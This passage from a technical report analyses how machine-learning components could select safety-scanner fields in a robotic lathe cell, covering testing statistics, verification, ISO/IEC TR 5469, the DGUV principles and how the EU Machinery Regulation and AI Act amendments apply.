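The choice of inputs can greatly change the calculated separation distance, even in careful work. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates this distance for a UR5 arm using a datasheet stopping time of 0.15 s and a human speed of 0.8 m/s, chosen because the workspace was small. At the 1.6 m/s used in the lathe cell, the person would cover another 18 cm before the arm stopped. A heavy tool that doubled the stopping time would add 12 cm even at the lower speed. A checker could not tell which of these assumptions suited a particular cell.

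Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the checker its own measurements. The checker can use the load on the arm's motors to detect when a workpiece is heavier than the weight listed in the order. The robot can also make a test stop with each new part while the cell is empty, and the checker can use the measured braking value. The layout is harder to check because a scanner cannot detect what is behind a crate. After every rearrangement, a person could walk around the edge of the scanner's field to confirm that it responds everywhere.

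A general AI model that interprets images should not be the only source of data on the gripper and the layout. Even if it identified the tool correctly 97% of the time, it would make a mistake about every three days in a cell with ten changeovers a day. It would be useful as a second check that stops the cell when its output differs from the entered data.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how reliably language models answer questions that people find easy. Four people first answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped every question that more than one of them got wrong. Even so, only 90.8% of the individual answers to the remaining questions, some of which were about images, were correct. A technician who glances at a gripper will probably also be wrong now and then.

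### Could the checker be proved correct?

Because the checker is short, developers could go beyond testing it and write a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The proof would show that the checker never accepts a radius below the formula's value for any permitted combination of speed, braking value and reaction time. It should also cover rounding, overflow and missing values so that, for example, a blank payload field does not count as zero kilograms.

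Writing such proofs by hand takes specialists a long time, but language models can now do much of the work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the software company Succinct used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write proofs of this kind. Succinct did not catch Claude taking any shortcut that would have compromised the verification. A checker of a few hundred lines is small, so the effort of verifying it is probably no longer a good reason to leave it unproved.

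People still have to state correctly what the proof should establish. Succinct also reports that a mistake in the definitions humans had to check weakened one of the theorems, although Claude had privately proved the stronger version that the original paper claimed. Succinct recommends writing these definitions by hand and using the language model only for the proofs. In the lathe cell, one safety engineer would write the distance formula and the limits, and another would read them.

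Even a program proved correct can give a wrong answer after a memory fault, so it needs a controller with two channels that check each other. The proof would also cover only the payload that somebody entered, which may differ from the one in the gripper. A proof is worth having, but the risk it removes was probably already the smallest in the system.

### A closed list of approved configurations

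Engineers can restrict the component to a short list of configurations they have already tested, instead of checking arbitrary values. Bajrami and colleagues use this approach for their recommendations because each field must pass an acceptance test.

Suppose the lathe cell has three fields, all for a speed of 1 m/s: 1.2 m for light blanks, 1.51 m for heavy ones and 2.56 m for the much heavier workpiece. That gives only nine combinations of field and workpiece. Three are correct, and three have a field that is too large, which reduces production somewhat. The other three are dangerous because the field is too small, by 0.31 m, 1.05 m or 1.36 m. An engineer can examine all nine and concentrate on preventing the dangerous ones, for instance by requiring a matching weight measurement before the software may select a smaller field.

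If the component must choose from a closed list of tested configurations, it can choose the wrong one but cannot produce an untested one. A closed list may also help an integrator follow existing guidance, because the ISO (2021) report on machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery covers only systems designed to act within specified limits.

The list has to stay short to keep the testing manageable. Twenty workpieces, three grippers and four layouts would already give 240 combinations. The cell also needs a safe default for any workpiece that is not on the list.

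### Falling back to a cautious setting

A runtime monitor overrides the learning component when it detects signs that the component may be wrong. In the lathe cell, these signs could include an unfamiliar image, a frozen camera, or a mismatch between the order and the measured weight. The component's confidence is a poor warning sign because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, as TR 5469 notes.

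Using the largest approved field is not always cautious enough. If the cell has only the two fields for light and heavy blanks, neither protects people when the arm carries the much heavier workpiece at 1 m/s. Combining the 1.51 m field with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s would be much safer, because the arm could then stop in time even if it braked at only 0.4 m/s². If the monitor has lost contact with the scanner, however, the robot should stop.

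The fallback also has to come early enough. Suppose the software selects the 1.2 m field for a light blank, but the arm is carrying a heavy one at 1 m/s. If the monitor detects the error when a person walking towards the arm is 1.25 m away, the person is already 26 cm too close for an immediate stop to be in time. The monitor should therefore finish its checks while the arm is still lifting the workpiece slowly.

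TR 5469 recommends barrier functions for systems with this kind of inertia. These calculations keep a machine within a region from which it can always reach a safe state. The UR10e controllers in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* use a barrier function.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated test of several protective measures together. For Hitachi, the institute used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in different ways. It then added measures to monitor and check the learned planner, and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The measures also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without them.

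Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but does not publish the rates of safe or completed scenarios. The test is good evidence that the measures complement each other, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a real robot using these measures would hit somebody.

### Introducing faults on purpose

Simulation is most useful for situations that would be dangerous or slow to create in a real cell. Engineers can enter the wrong payload, freeze the camera image, leave the old gripper length in the controller or delay a signal, and see whether the checker and the monitor respond. They can also combine conditions, such as a wrong payload and a worker crouching behind the table.

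If an apparently minor network fault adds 0.2 s to the reaction time in the lathe cell, the arm and a person approaching each other come 52 cm closer before the brakes engage, so the required field grows from 1.51 m to 2.03 m. Tests on a fault-free network would not reveal this problem.

The simulator needs validation too. TR 5469 recommends checking whether it suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, calculates correctly and reproduces real-world measurements. If it doesn't model worn brakes or crouching people, successful runs provide no evidence about those conditions, however many there are. Engineers should at least measure some real stops and compare them with simulated ones.

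### Tests in the real cell

In the physical acceptance test, a tester stops the arm from full speed while it carries the heaviest permitted workpiece, walks into the field from several sides, and checks that each configuration activates when it should. The tester repeats the stops because braking varies a little each time.

A tester who records only whether each stop passed loses most of the information. If all ten stops in a test pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the tester instead measures the ten stopping distances, and they average 25 cm and differ by only about a centimetre, a stop of 35 cm looks very unlikely under the same conditions.

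These tests work well for a few fixed configurations, but they cannot cover a component that may produce thousands. Such a component needs a silent trial, in which the software chooses settings during normal production and records them while the cell keeps using the settings that engineers approved. Engineers can then compare the two sets and investigate every disagreement. If the software chose a smaller field than the engineers did, a stopping test can show whether the smaller field is large enough.

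A silent trial exposes the component to real lighting, orders and time pressure without endangering anyone. However, it cannot show how workers would behave around a moving boundary, because the boundary stays fixed during the trial. The trial may also take a long time to produce enough choices to evaluate.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose each choice has the same probability p of being unsafe, and the choices are independent. The probability that n choices in a row are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

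(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a component makes 3,000 choices and none is unsafe, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of its choices are unsafe. In a cell that is reconfigured ten times a day, it takes 300 days to collect that many choices.

One unsafe choice in a thousand is still far too many. If the cell is reconfigured ten times a day, it would receive an unsafe configuration every 100 days on average, or about 36 times in ten years. Most of these configurations would probably injure nobody, because someone would also have to approach the arm at the wrong moment. But a performance level limits dangerous failures of the safety function, whether or not anyone is nearby.

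The upper limit of level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this takes about 3 million test hours without a dangerous failure, by the same reasoning as above applied to hours instead of choices. One cell running day and night would need 342 years to complete the test. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

A hundred cells could collect 3 million hours in about three and a half years, but only if the cells' conditions were similar enough to pool the results. That is doubtful because traffic differed so much between the two similar cells that Bajrami and colleagues observed.

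Engineers can also express the limit per choice. With ten reconfigurations a day, meeting it would require fewer than one unsafe choice in about 417,000, and demonstrating that would take 1.25 million choices without an error. A simulator might run that many in a day or so, but the result would be valid only for errors that the simulator can reproduce.

Propose-and-check makes the required testing much more manageable. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, the checker must miss fewer than one in 417 of the unsafe ones. Engineers could demonstrate this by giving the checker 1,250 deliberately unsafe proposals, provided it rejects them all. Together with the 3,000 choices from the silent trial, this would give a combined confidence of at least 90%.

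The calculation holds only if the deliberate errors resemble the ones the component makes. If half its unsafe proposals come from an incorrect payload weight that the checker also uses, the checker will miss them, and the cell will still receive an unsafe configuration about every 200 days. Giving the checker an independent measurement of the weight would improve safety far more than another million test runs.

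The tests also need to be independent. A thousand changeovers between the same two blanks under the same lamp are close to one trial repeated a thousand times. Developers can also adjust a model until it passes a set of tests without improving it elsewhere, which is called overfitting. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that the same statistical methods largely suit learned and conventional software, but that learned software needs extra care to avoid overfitting. People who did not train the model should therefore supply the final test cases, and the developers should not see those cases beforehand.

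The limit for level d, one dangerous failure per million hours, applies to the whole safety function. Failures of the scanner, controller and brakes count toward it, so the selecting software must fail dangerously less often than the limit allows.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 is the main international guidance on using AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It sorts AI systems both by how they are used and by how well engineers can show that the technology is safe.

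The usage levels run from A1 to D. The report does not discuss a cell like this one, but the levels would plausibly apply as follows.

| Design in the lathe cell | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software switches the field by itself | A1 | It makes automatic decisions within a safety function |
| Learned software only looks for faults in the scanner | A2 | It supports the safety function but does not make its decisions |
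| An advisory system proposes a field that an engineer tests | B2 | It helps with development and has no role in operation |
| Learned software can slow the robot but never raise the scanner's limits | C | It affects how often the scanner has to act |
| A camera records traffic and has no connection to the robot | D | It cannot affect the safety function |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient methods were known when the report appeared. A small set of readable rules for choosing a field could be Class I. A deep neural network that identifies workpieces would more likely be Class II or III.

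TR 5469 permits learning during operation only at level D, so a selector that kept adjusting itself in the lathe cell would fall outside its scheme. For systems whose correct answers are hard to define, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, the report offers the option of changing the design so that the risk no longer depends on the learned part, which moves the system to level C. A good checker with independent inputs would do this for the field selector, but one that shared the selector's payload data arguably would not.

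For technology that needs additional methods, the report lists four questions about the test data. In the lathe cell, they would be:

- Is there test data for every hazard in the risk assessment, including jams and unfamiliar workpieces?
- Does it cover reasonable variations, such as an oily blank, a different gripper or a technician lying on the floor?
- Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough, for the error rate that the cell requires?
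- Does the result stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the light?

A supplier can pass a silent trial with thousands of ordinary changeovers and still fail at the first rare but serious event. TR 5469 therefore suggests including such events more often in the test data than they occur in reality. Engineers then have to correct for the higher frequency when they estimate an overall error rate.

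The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts and will contain actual requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part, on requirements, as a project for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers the second, which gives guidance. The third contains application examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. None of the parts seems to have been published yet, so an integrator cannot claim conformity with them.

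According to BSI, the specification comes from a joint group of AI experts and functional safety experts. Germany's accident insurers also take part. DGUV's *Intelligent technical systems and the working environment* reports that their research institute is also developing test methods for AI in machinery, for example in assistance functions.

### The DGUV Test principles

DGUV Test, the insurers' testing organisation, had already published a stricter and much shorter document, *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). The table applies its ten principles to the lathe cell.

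| Principle | Application in the lathe cell |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefer conventional technology where it can do the task | Select the field by weight; use learning only to analyse traffic in the aisle |
| 2. Do not treat an assistance system as a safety function | A camera that warns workers cannot replace the scanner |
| 3. Continuous learning must not endanger safety functions | Stop the selector from learning before the acceptance test |
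| 4. The "decision-maker" must be safe | Give the final decision to the checker |
| 5. Monitor the quality of the data | Compare the payload in the order with the measured weight |
| 6. Record the data behind decisions | Store the time, workpiece, proposal and result |
| 7. Design the decision-maker to a functional safety standard | Run the checker on a controller that meets the required performance level |
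| 8. Do not suggest safety that does not exist | Display the active field and let people override or stop the system |
| 9. Protect the system against manipulation | Prevent both intruders and the selector from editing the checker's limits |
| 10. Observe the system in use | Review rejected proposals and near misses at regular intervals |

The first principle would rule out a neural network for choosing between light and heavy blanks, because a scale can do the same job. This seems right, even though DGUV Test acknowledges that it may have to change or abandon the principle as technology progresses. The case for machine learning is stronger for tasks that no simple sensor can do adequately, such as telling a person from a driverless vehicle.

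DGUV Test does not completely exclude AI from the decision-maker, but it sets conditions for the data, hardware and software. It also notes that the usual functional safety standards contained no specific requirements for AI in 2021. A developer using a neural network as the decision-maker would therefore have to follow a standard that did not explain how to assess one, a problem that using a conventional checker avoids.

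### What a safety case must argue

A safety case is meant to show that the cell as a whole is safe, which passing individual tests does not show. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

For runtime selection in the lathe cell, the main claim might be that whenever the arm can move, the active field is large enough for the arm's speed, workpiece and surroundings, with fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A claim that the model is 99.9% accurate would be a poor substitute, because it covers only one part of the system and gives a field that is too large the same weight as one that is too small.

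The developer would then have to support several narrower claims. Stopping tests can show that each approved field is large enough, and a proof or tests with the deliberately unsafe proposals can show that the checker rejects all other fields. It is harder to show that the payload, layout and braking values are correct at the moment of each decision. The developer also has to show that switching between fields is safe, because a switch between two fields that are each safe on their own can restart the arm beside a person.

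A good safety case also states its assumptions and what would prove them wrong. One assumption in the lathe cell's distance formula is that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If recordings show workers running past at the end of the shift, the engineer has to enlarge the field, slow the robot or keep people from running there. Someone other than the developer should look for such cases, because developers tend to test the situations they had in mind when they built the system.

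An advisory system needs a simpler safety case. The developer has to show that a competent engineer reviews each proposal and that the acceptance test would expose a dangerous one. They could test the review by planting deliberate mistakes in the proposals and counting how many the engineers find.

### When to validate again

The evidence applies to a particular model, set of data and cell. A change in any of them can make part of it obsolete.

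| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New workpiece or gripper | Braking value, tool length, contact forces | Risk assessment and stopping test; force measurements if the cell permits contact |
| Moved table, scanner or aisle | The scanner's view and the areas people can reach | A walk around the field and a review of the layout |
| Brake repair, or wear | Stopping distance | Stopping test with the heaviest workpiece |
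| Retrained or compressed model | The measured error rate | The complete test set, the fault simulations and a new silent trial |
| New camera, lighting or work clothes | The similarity between the test images and the cell | Detection tests under the new conditions |
| Edited checker or limits | The proof and the rejection tests | Both |
| A near miss, or more rejected proposals | The assumed types and frequency of errors | An investigation, with runtime selection switched off until it ends |

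Developers need to run the complete test set after retraining a model, because new training data can affect all of its behaviour. If a developer adds pictures of crouching technicians, for example, the model may get better at recognising them and worse at recognising people carrying boxes. In conventional software, by contrast, a programmer can often correct one function and show that the others have not changed.

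Switching to another workpiece on the approved list should not require revalidation. If each of ten daily changeovers required a half-hour stopping test, the cell would lose five hours of production a day. The engineer has to define beforehand which changes the existing evidence covers, and the software should not select a field for any other change.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, such as when brakes wear, a lens gets dirty, or a new canteen brings more people through the aisle. DGUV Test therefore expects manufacturers to collect information from the field and review it regularly. The manufacturer depends on the employer to report other changes, such as a moved table or replaced lamps. The purchase contract should state who reports such changes, and the cell should return to a fixed, approved configuration when a scheduled review is overdue.

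## What does European product law require of such a component?

To sell a learning component in the European Union, a supplier needs a conformity assessment as well as good test results. In this procedure, the manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it or putting it into service. The Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027.

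The new law now explicitly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it separately. Its definition of a safety function is slightly wider than the one engineers use, because it is enough that a failure could increase a risk. A program that switches the lathe cell's scanner between fields clearly performs such a function.

### Who carries out the assessment

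The Machinery Regulation sorts products into three groups. Annex I lists the riskier ones in two parts.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed in Part A of Annex I | Always a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised |
| Listed in Part B | The manufacturer alone, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
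| Not listed, such as an ordinary robot cell | The manufacturer alone |

Part A has six categories, according to the European Parliament's summary. Four are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and systems built into machinery, both with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

A manufacturer whose product falls under Part A can have a notified body examine a sample of the product, approve the company's whole quality system, or examine one individual unit. The last option would suit an integrator who builds a single lathe cell. If the integrator developed the learning system, the notified body assesses that system but not the rest of the cell. If the integrator bought a selector that a notified body had already assessed, the cell does not need a second certificate just because it contains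 the selector.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A selector that keeps adjusting itself in the factory clearly qualifies. But most neural networks stop learning when the developer freezes them after training, and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such networks count.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the category includes pre-trained neural networks and even reinforcement learning systems frozen after training. It reasons that learning makes these systems unpredictable, regardless of when the learning happened. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming any. It also sells the kind of assessment that its reading would make compulsory.

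The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give better support for this broad reading. In the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), they justify outside assessment by citing the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems. A frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that is still learning. If it mistakes a heavy blank for a light one, an engineer cannot find the reason by reading its code.

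The wording favours a narrower reading that excludes frozen models. In ordinary English, something "self-evolving" changes itself, and a frozen model changes only when its developer retrains it. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which makes most sense if that behaviour can change after the sale. The list's history supports the same reading. The 2021 proposal covered all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and lawmakers replaced this with the present wording. However, they may only have wanted to exclude conventional software.

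Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen selector meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed its rule for telling blanks apart.

The narrow reading fits the words better, while the broad one fits the reasons lawmakers gave for them. The choice matters more for some suppliers than for others:

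| How the frozen selector reaches the factory | Assessment on the narrow reading | Assessment on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold inside a safety controller | Probably Part B, as a "logic unit"; a notified body unless harmonised standards cover the AI | Notified body |
| Sold as software alone | Probably the manufacturer alone | Notified body |
| Developed by the integrator for its own cell | The integrator alone | Notified body, for the selector only |

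For now, the case in the first row probably has to go to a notified body on either reading. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts are reviewing about 670 standards, and the Commission will restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. The revised ISO 10218 would be an obvious candidate for such a restriction, because KAN reported that its final drafts did not support self-developing AI in safety functions.

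The dispute matters most for an integrator that builds a frozen selector into its own cell. On the narrow reading, nobody outside the company has to check the selector before people start working beside the robot. Until the dispute is settled, the cautious course is to involve a notified body.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation but has not settled the question either. It told the expert group that the guide would not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group had endorsed four chapters by 11 November 2026, on protection against corruption, seating, vibrations and overhead power lines. The Commission guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

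### Settings that the machine changes by itself

Annex III contains the rules on what a component may do, and they apply whoever carries out the assessment. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is the most important for a learning selector. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The control system itself must prevent such changes, so a warning in the manual is not enough.

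How this section applies depends heavily on the word "could". It seems more reasonable to judge the control system as a whole than to read the word literally. A literal reading might exclude any selector that could ever choose the 1.2 m field for a heavy blank, and no developer can rule that out for a learned model. If the selector requests the wrong field and an independent weight measurement blocks the request, the setting never changes. A propose-and-check design therefore fits this section much better than a selector that acts alone, provided the checker has its own measurements.

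Under section 1.2.1, control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet three further requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe, and record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.

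The record for the lathe cell's selector could be short. With ten changeovers a day, a year's log would contain 3,650 choices, each listed with the workpiece, the measured weight and the chosen field. The Regulation is less clear about what a system that sets the speed from camera images would have to keep. At 30 images a second, a cell running day and night would process about 950 million images a year, and the Regulation does not specify whether they are part of the decision data.

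The record exists only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. This section gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to it. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a frozen selector would not need to produce the record. But all machinery must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

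### Restarts, modes and shared spaces

Section 1.2.3 applies when a new setting takes effect. As a rule, a machine may start, restart or significantly change its operating conditions only when somebody deliberately operates a control. A machine in automatic mode may do all three without anyone operating a control, provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

The exception allows the lathe cell to switch fields between two orders while nobody is near. It does not cover a restart after the field has shrunk around a worker, or software that resumes production while an engineer is still behind the table, so the manufacturer has to prevent both.

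Under section 1.2.5, a machine with several operating modes that need different protective measures must have a mode selector lockable in each position. An access code or similar method may replace the selector if it restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The Regulation defines an operator as a person, so software that switches the cell from automatic to manual mode by itself is hard to reconcile with this section. Switching between scanner fields is easier to defend, because the robot stays in automatic mode and the same device protects people throughout. An assessor could still object that each field, with its own speed limit, is a separate mode.

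The section is stricter when a machine has to run with a protective device disabled. It then allows dangerous movement only while a person holds down a control, and only under reduced risk. If the manufacturer cannot meet these conditions, it must create a safe zone through other measures. A learned component that decided when to suspend the lathe cell's light curtain would need such a measure.

Section 1.3.7 covers shared spaces. It requires manufacturers to adapt their protection against dangerous contact, and against the psychological stress that interaction with the machine may cause, both to people who interact with it and to those who only work near it. A field boundary that moves without explanation could cause such stress. Section 1.1.6 adds that self-evolving machines should, where relevant, tell operators what they are going to do and why. Displaying the active field at the table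 would be a simple way to do part of this.

Section 1.3.7 also requires manufacturers to provide devices and tools for clearing blockages safely where blockages are likely. Many accidents happen while people clear faults, so a supplier who tested a selector only in undisturbed production would have a weak case.

### Can software adjust a scanner "intentionally"?

Section 1.4.3 says protective devices must be adjustable "only by means of an intentional action", which is the hardest requirement for runtime selection to meet. The lathe cell's scanner is a protective device, and its field is the main thing anyone would adjust.

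One could argue that software may never change the field, because only people have intentions. The neighbouring section 1.4.2.3 supports this view, since it permits certain adjustable guards, such as a hood that leaves only the working part of a blade exposed, to adjust "manually or automatically". Lawmakers evidently had wording to allow automatic adjustment, but they did not use it for protective devices.

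But the sentence is clearly also meant to stop a knock, vibration or careless handling from altering a safeguard unnoticed. The old Directive contains the same requirement, and mobile robots have long switched scanner fields automatically as they drive. The usual justification would be that an engineer intentionally adjusted the scanner at commissioning by storing each field and the condition for using it. The software then selects a stored field without adjusting the device.

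This argument is convincing for a closed list of tested fields with fixed conditions, such as "use the 1.2 m field when the measured weight is below 2 kg". It is weaker if a neural network decides when the condition holds, because the engineer intended the small field for light blanks, not for everything the network classifies as a light blank. It fails for a component that generates new field sizes, because nobody intended those values. No court ruling or official guidance seems to have addressed this point.

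A company can avoid the uncertainty at product changeovers by having a worker confirm the new field at a panel outside the cell. If each confirmation took ten seconds, ten a day would take less than two minutes in total. The confirmation is intentional only if the worker can see which field the software has requested and which workpiece is in the gripper.

Nobody could confirm each change to a speed limit that changes many times a second. But a system such as FreeMove does not need to adjust its sensors to set that limit. It applies one fixed rule to changing measurements, so section 1.4.3 is less of an obstacle to calculating speed live than to letting a learned model choose the field.

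### Three systems compared

The requirements affect an advisory tool, a frozen selector and a continually learning one very differently.

| | Advisory tool | Frozen model that selects approved fields | Model that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs a safety function | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Self-evolving | Does not matter | Disputed | Yes |
| Assessment | None for the tool; the manufacturer assesses the cell | Depends on the reading and on how it is sold | Notified body |
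| Control of settings, 1.2.1 | An engineer makes the change | Acceptable if the cell blocks dangerous choices | Acceptable only within limits fixed beforehand |
| Intentional adjustment, 1.4.3 | Met | Arguable | Very hard to meet if it controls the field directly |

Bajrami and colleagues' camera system is clearly an advisory tool, since its purpose is to reduce lost production. Novak and colleagues' barrier-placing agent is meant to reduce risk, but it never becomes part of the cell. In both cases, the manufacturer of the cell remains responsible for the values it adopts, even if the tool proposed a field that is too small.

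The Machinery Regulation does not prohibit a model that keeps learning, since its references to a "learning phase" would otherwise be pointless. But a notified body assesses the model as it exists at the time, and the model may behave differently a month later. The manufacturer would therefore have to show that every later version stays within limits that the model cannot change.

The most promising way to do this is to have a conventional checker with its own measurements make the final decision. Part A covers machine learning systems that ensure safety functions, and a manufacturer could argue that the checker ensures the safety function while the learning model only makes suggestions. The model might then fall outside Part A, even if it never stops learning. A notified body would probably want evidence that the checker can reject every dangerous proposal.

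### When the user becomes the manufacturer

After the sale, the employer may want to add a learning component or change the settings. Some changes make the employer a manufacturer in the eyes of the law. The test is whether the change is a substantial modification, which the Machinery Regulation defines by four conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally after its sale or first use.
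2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The fourth condition excludes more than one might expect, as these changes to the lathe cell illustrate.

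| Change by the employer | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m field with the speed reduced to 0.77 m/s | No | The distance formula still holds, so the risk does not rise |
| Much heavier workpiece that the manual allows for | No | The manufacturer foresaw it |
| The same workpiece, unforeseen, with the existing scanner set to 2.56 m | Probably not | The cell needs a new setting but no new device |
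| The same workpiece, unforeseen, with a second scanner wired into the safety controller | Yes | The added risk requires a new device and a changed control system |
| Learned selector that switches the fields, with a new weight sensor to block wrong choices | Probably | It creates a new hazard, and the sensor changes the control system |
| 1.2 m field with the speed left at 1 m/s | Probably not | The cell is dangerous, but restoring the old field would correct it |

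The employer in the last row, who makes the field 31 cm too small, probably does not become a manufacturer, even though the change could injure someone. The employer's separate duties towards workers have to cover that case.

An employer who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a risk assessment, technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and the CE marking. If the new selector counts as self-evolving, the employer also needs a notified body. The obligations cover only the affected machine, so a change to the robot need not lead to a new assessment of the lathe. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they make any change that might affect compliance.

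A company that develops a selector for its own cell has these duties even if it never sells the selector. According to the recitals, someone who builds machinery for their own use is also a manufacturer.

If the supplier planned to retrain the model and covered the retraining in the original risk assessment, installing the supplier's new version does not meet the second condition. A general statement that updates may follow should not be enough, because under the recitals the assessment should address the risks of the planned updates. For example, a supplier might plan to add new blanks below 5 kg without changing the list of fields or the checker.

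### What changed in July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied directly. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that requires third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. These requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A of the Act's list of product laws, which included machinery.

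*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that classifies it as high-risk. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Besides the requirements for the AI system, they must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

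The classification rule makes the argument about frozen models more important. Under the narrow reading, a frozen selector built into a cell needs no third-party assessment by a notified body. It would then probably not be high-risk, so the integrator would also be exempt from the new AI requirements.

No draft delegated act seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Different rules therefore apply in three periods:

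| Period | Rules for a learning component in machinery |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive, which has no requirements specific to machine learning |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the present Annex III and a notified body for self-evolving systems |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same, with the AI requirements added to Annex III |

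Products that manufacturers have placed on the market under the Directive may remain on sale. Old type-examination certificates stay valid until they expire, but the European Commission told its expert group that products must still comply with any new requirements that apply to them. A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers AI, cybersecurity or both.

Lawmakers provided a temporary rule for the middle period. Until machinery has its own standards, a high-risk system that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act counts as meeting the AI requirements of Annex III. This rule is of limited use at present because the AI Act standards are late, which the European Union itself gives as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and because the AI requirements are not yet in Annex III. A manufacturer can use the standards as good practice once they exist, but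 for a little over 18 months it will not be bound by any AI-specific requirements equivalent to those of the AI Act.

### One set of rules or two

Lawmakers moved machinery because they expected the two laws to overlap and wanted simpler rules for the sector. Without the move, an integrator selling a learned selector would have had to show under the Machinery Regulation that the selector cannot make dangerous changes, and under the AI Act that it is accurate and robust, using much of the same evidence for both. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union, and few are likely to employ specialists in AI law. A single set of requirements could also be more precise, for example by stating what an AI system must record when it changes a protective field.

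The overlap was a weaker reason than it might seem for removing machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Act already lets companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, as the European Union acknowledges in the amending regulation's recitals. The Commission could have explained how to do this for machinery and kept the direct requirements in place.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. They argue that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, and that standards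 cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

Their point about standards is sound, since manufacturers are free not to use them. The complaint about the two years is a less convincing argument against the move itself. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products of this kind from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed in Section A. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation will at least require a notified body for self-evolving safety systems.

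Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The July amendment already defines a safety function by the purpose the provider declares, and the recitals exclude systems meant solely to optimise performance. A supplier might present a field selector as a productivity tool, but for now it should still count as a safety component, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. The unions' concern would become serious if lawmakers removed that part of the definition.

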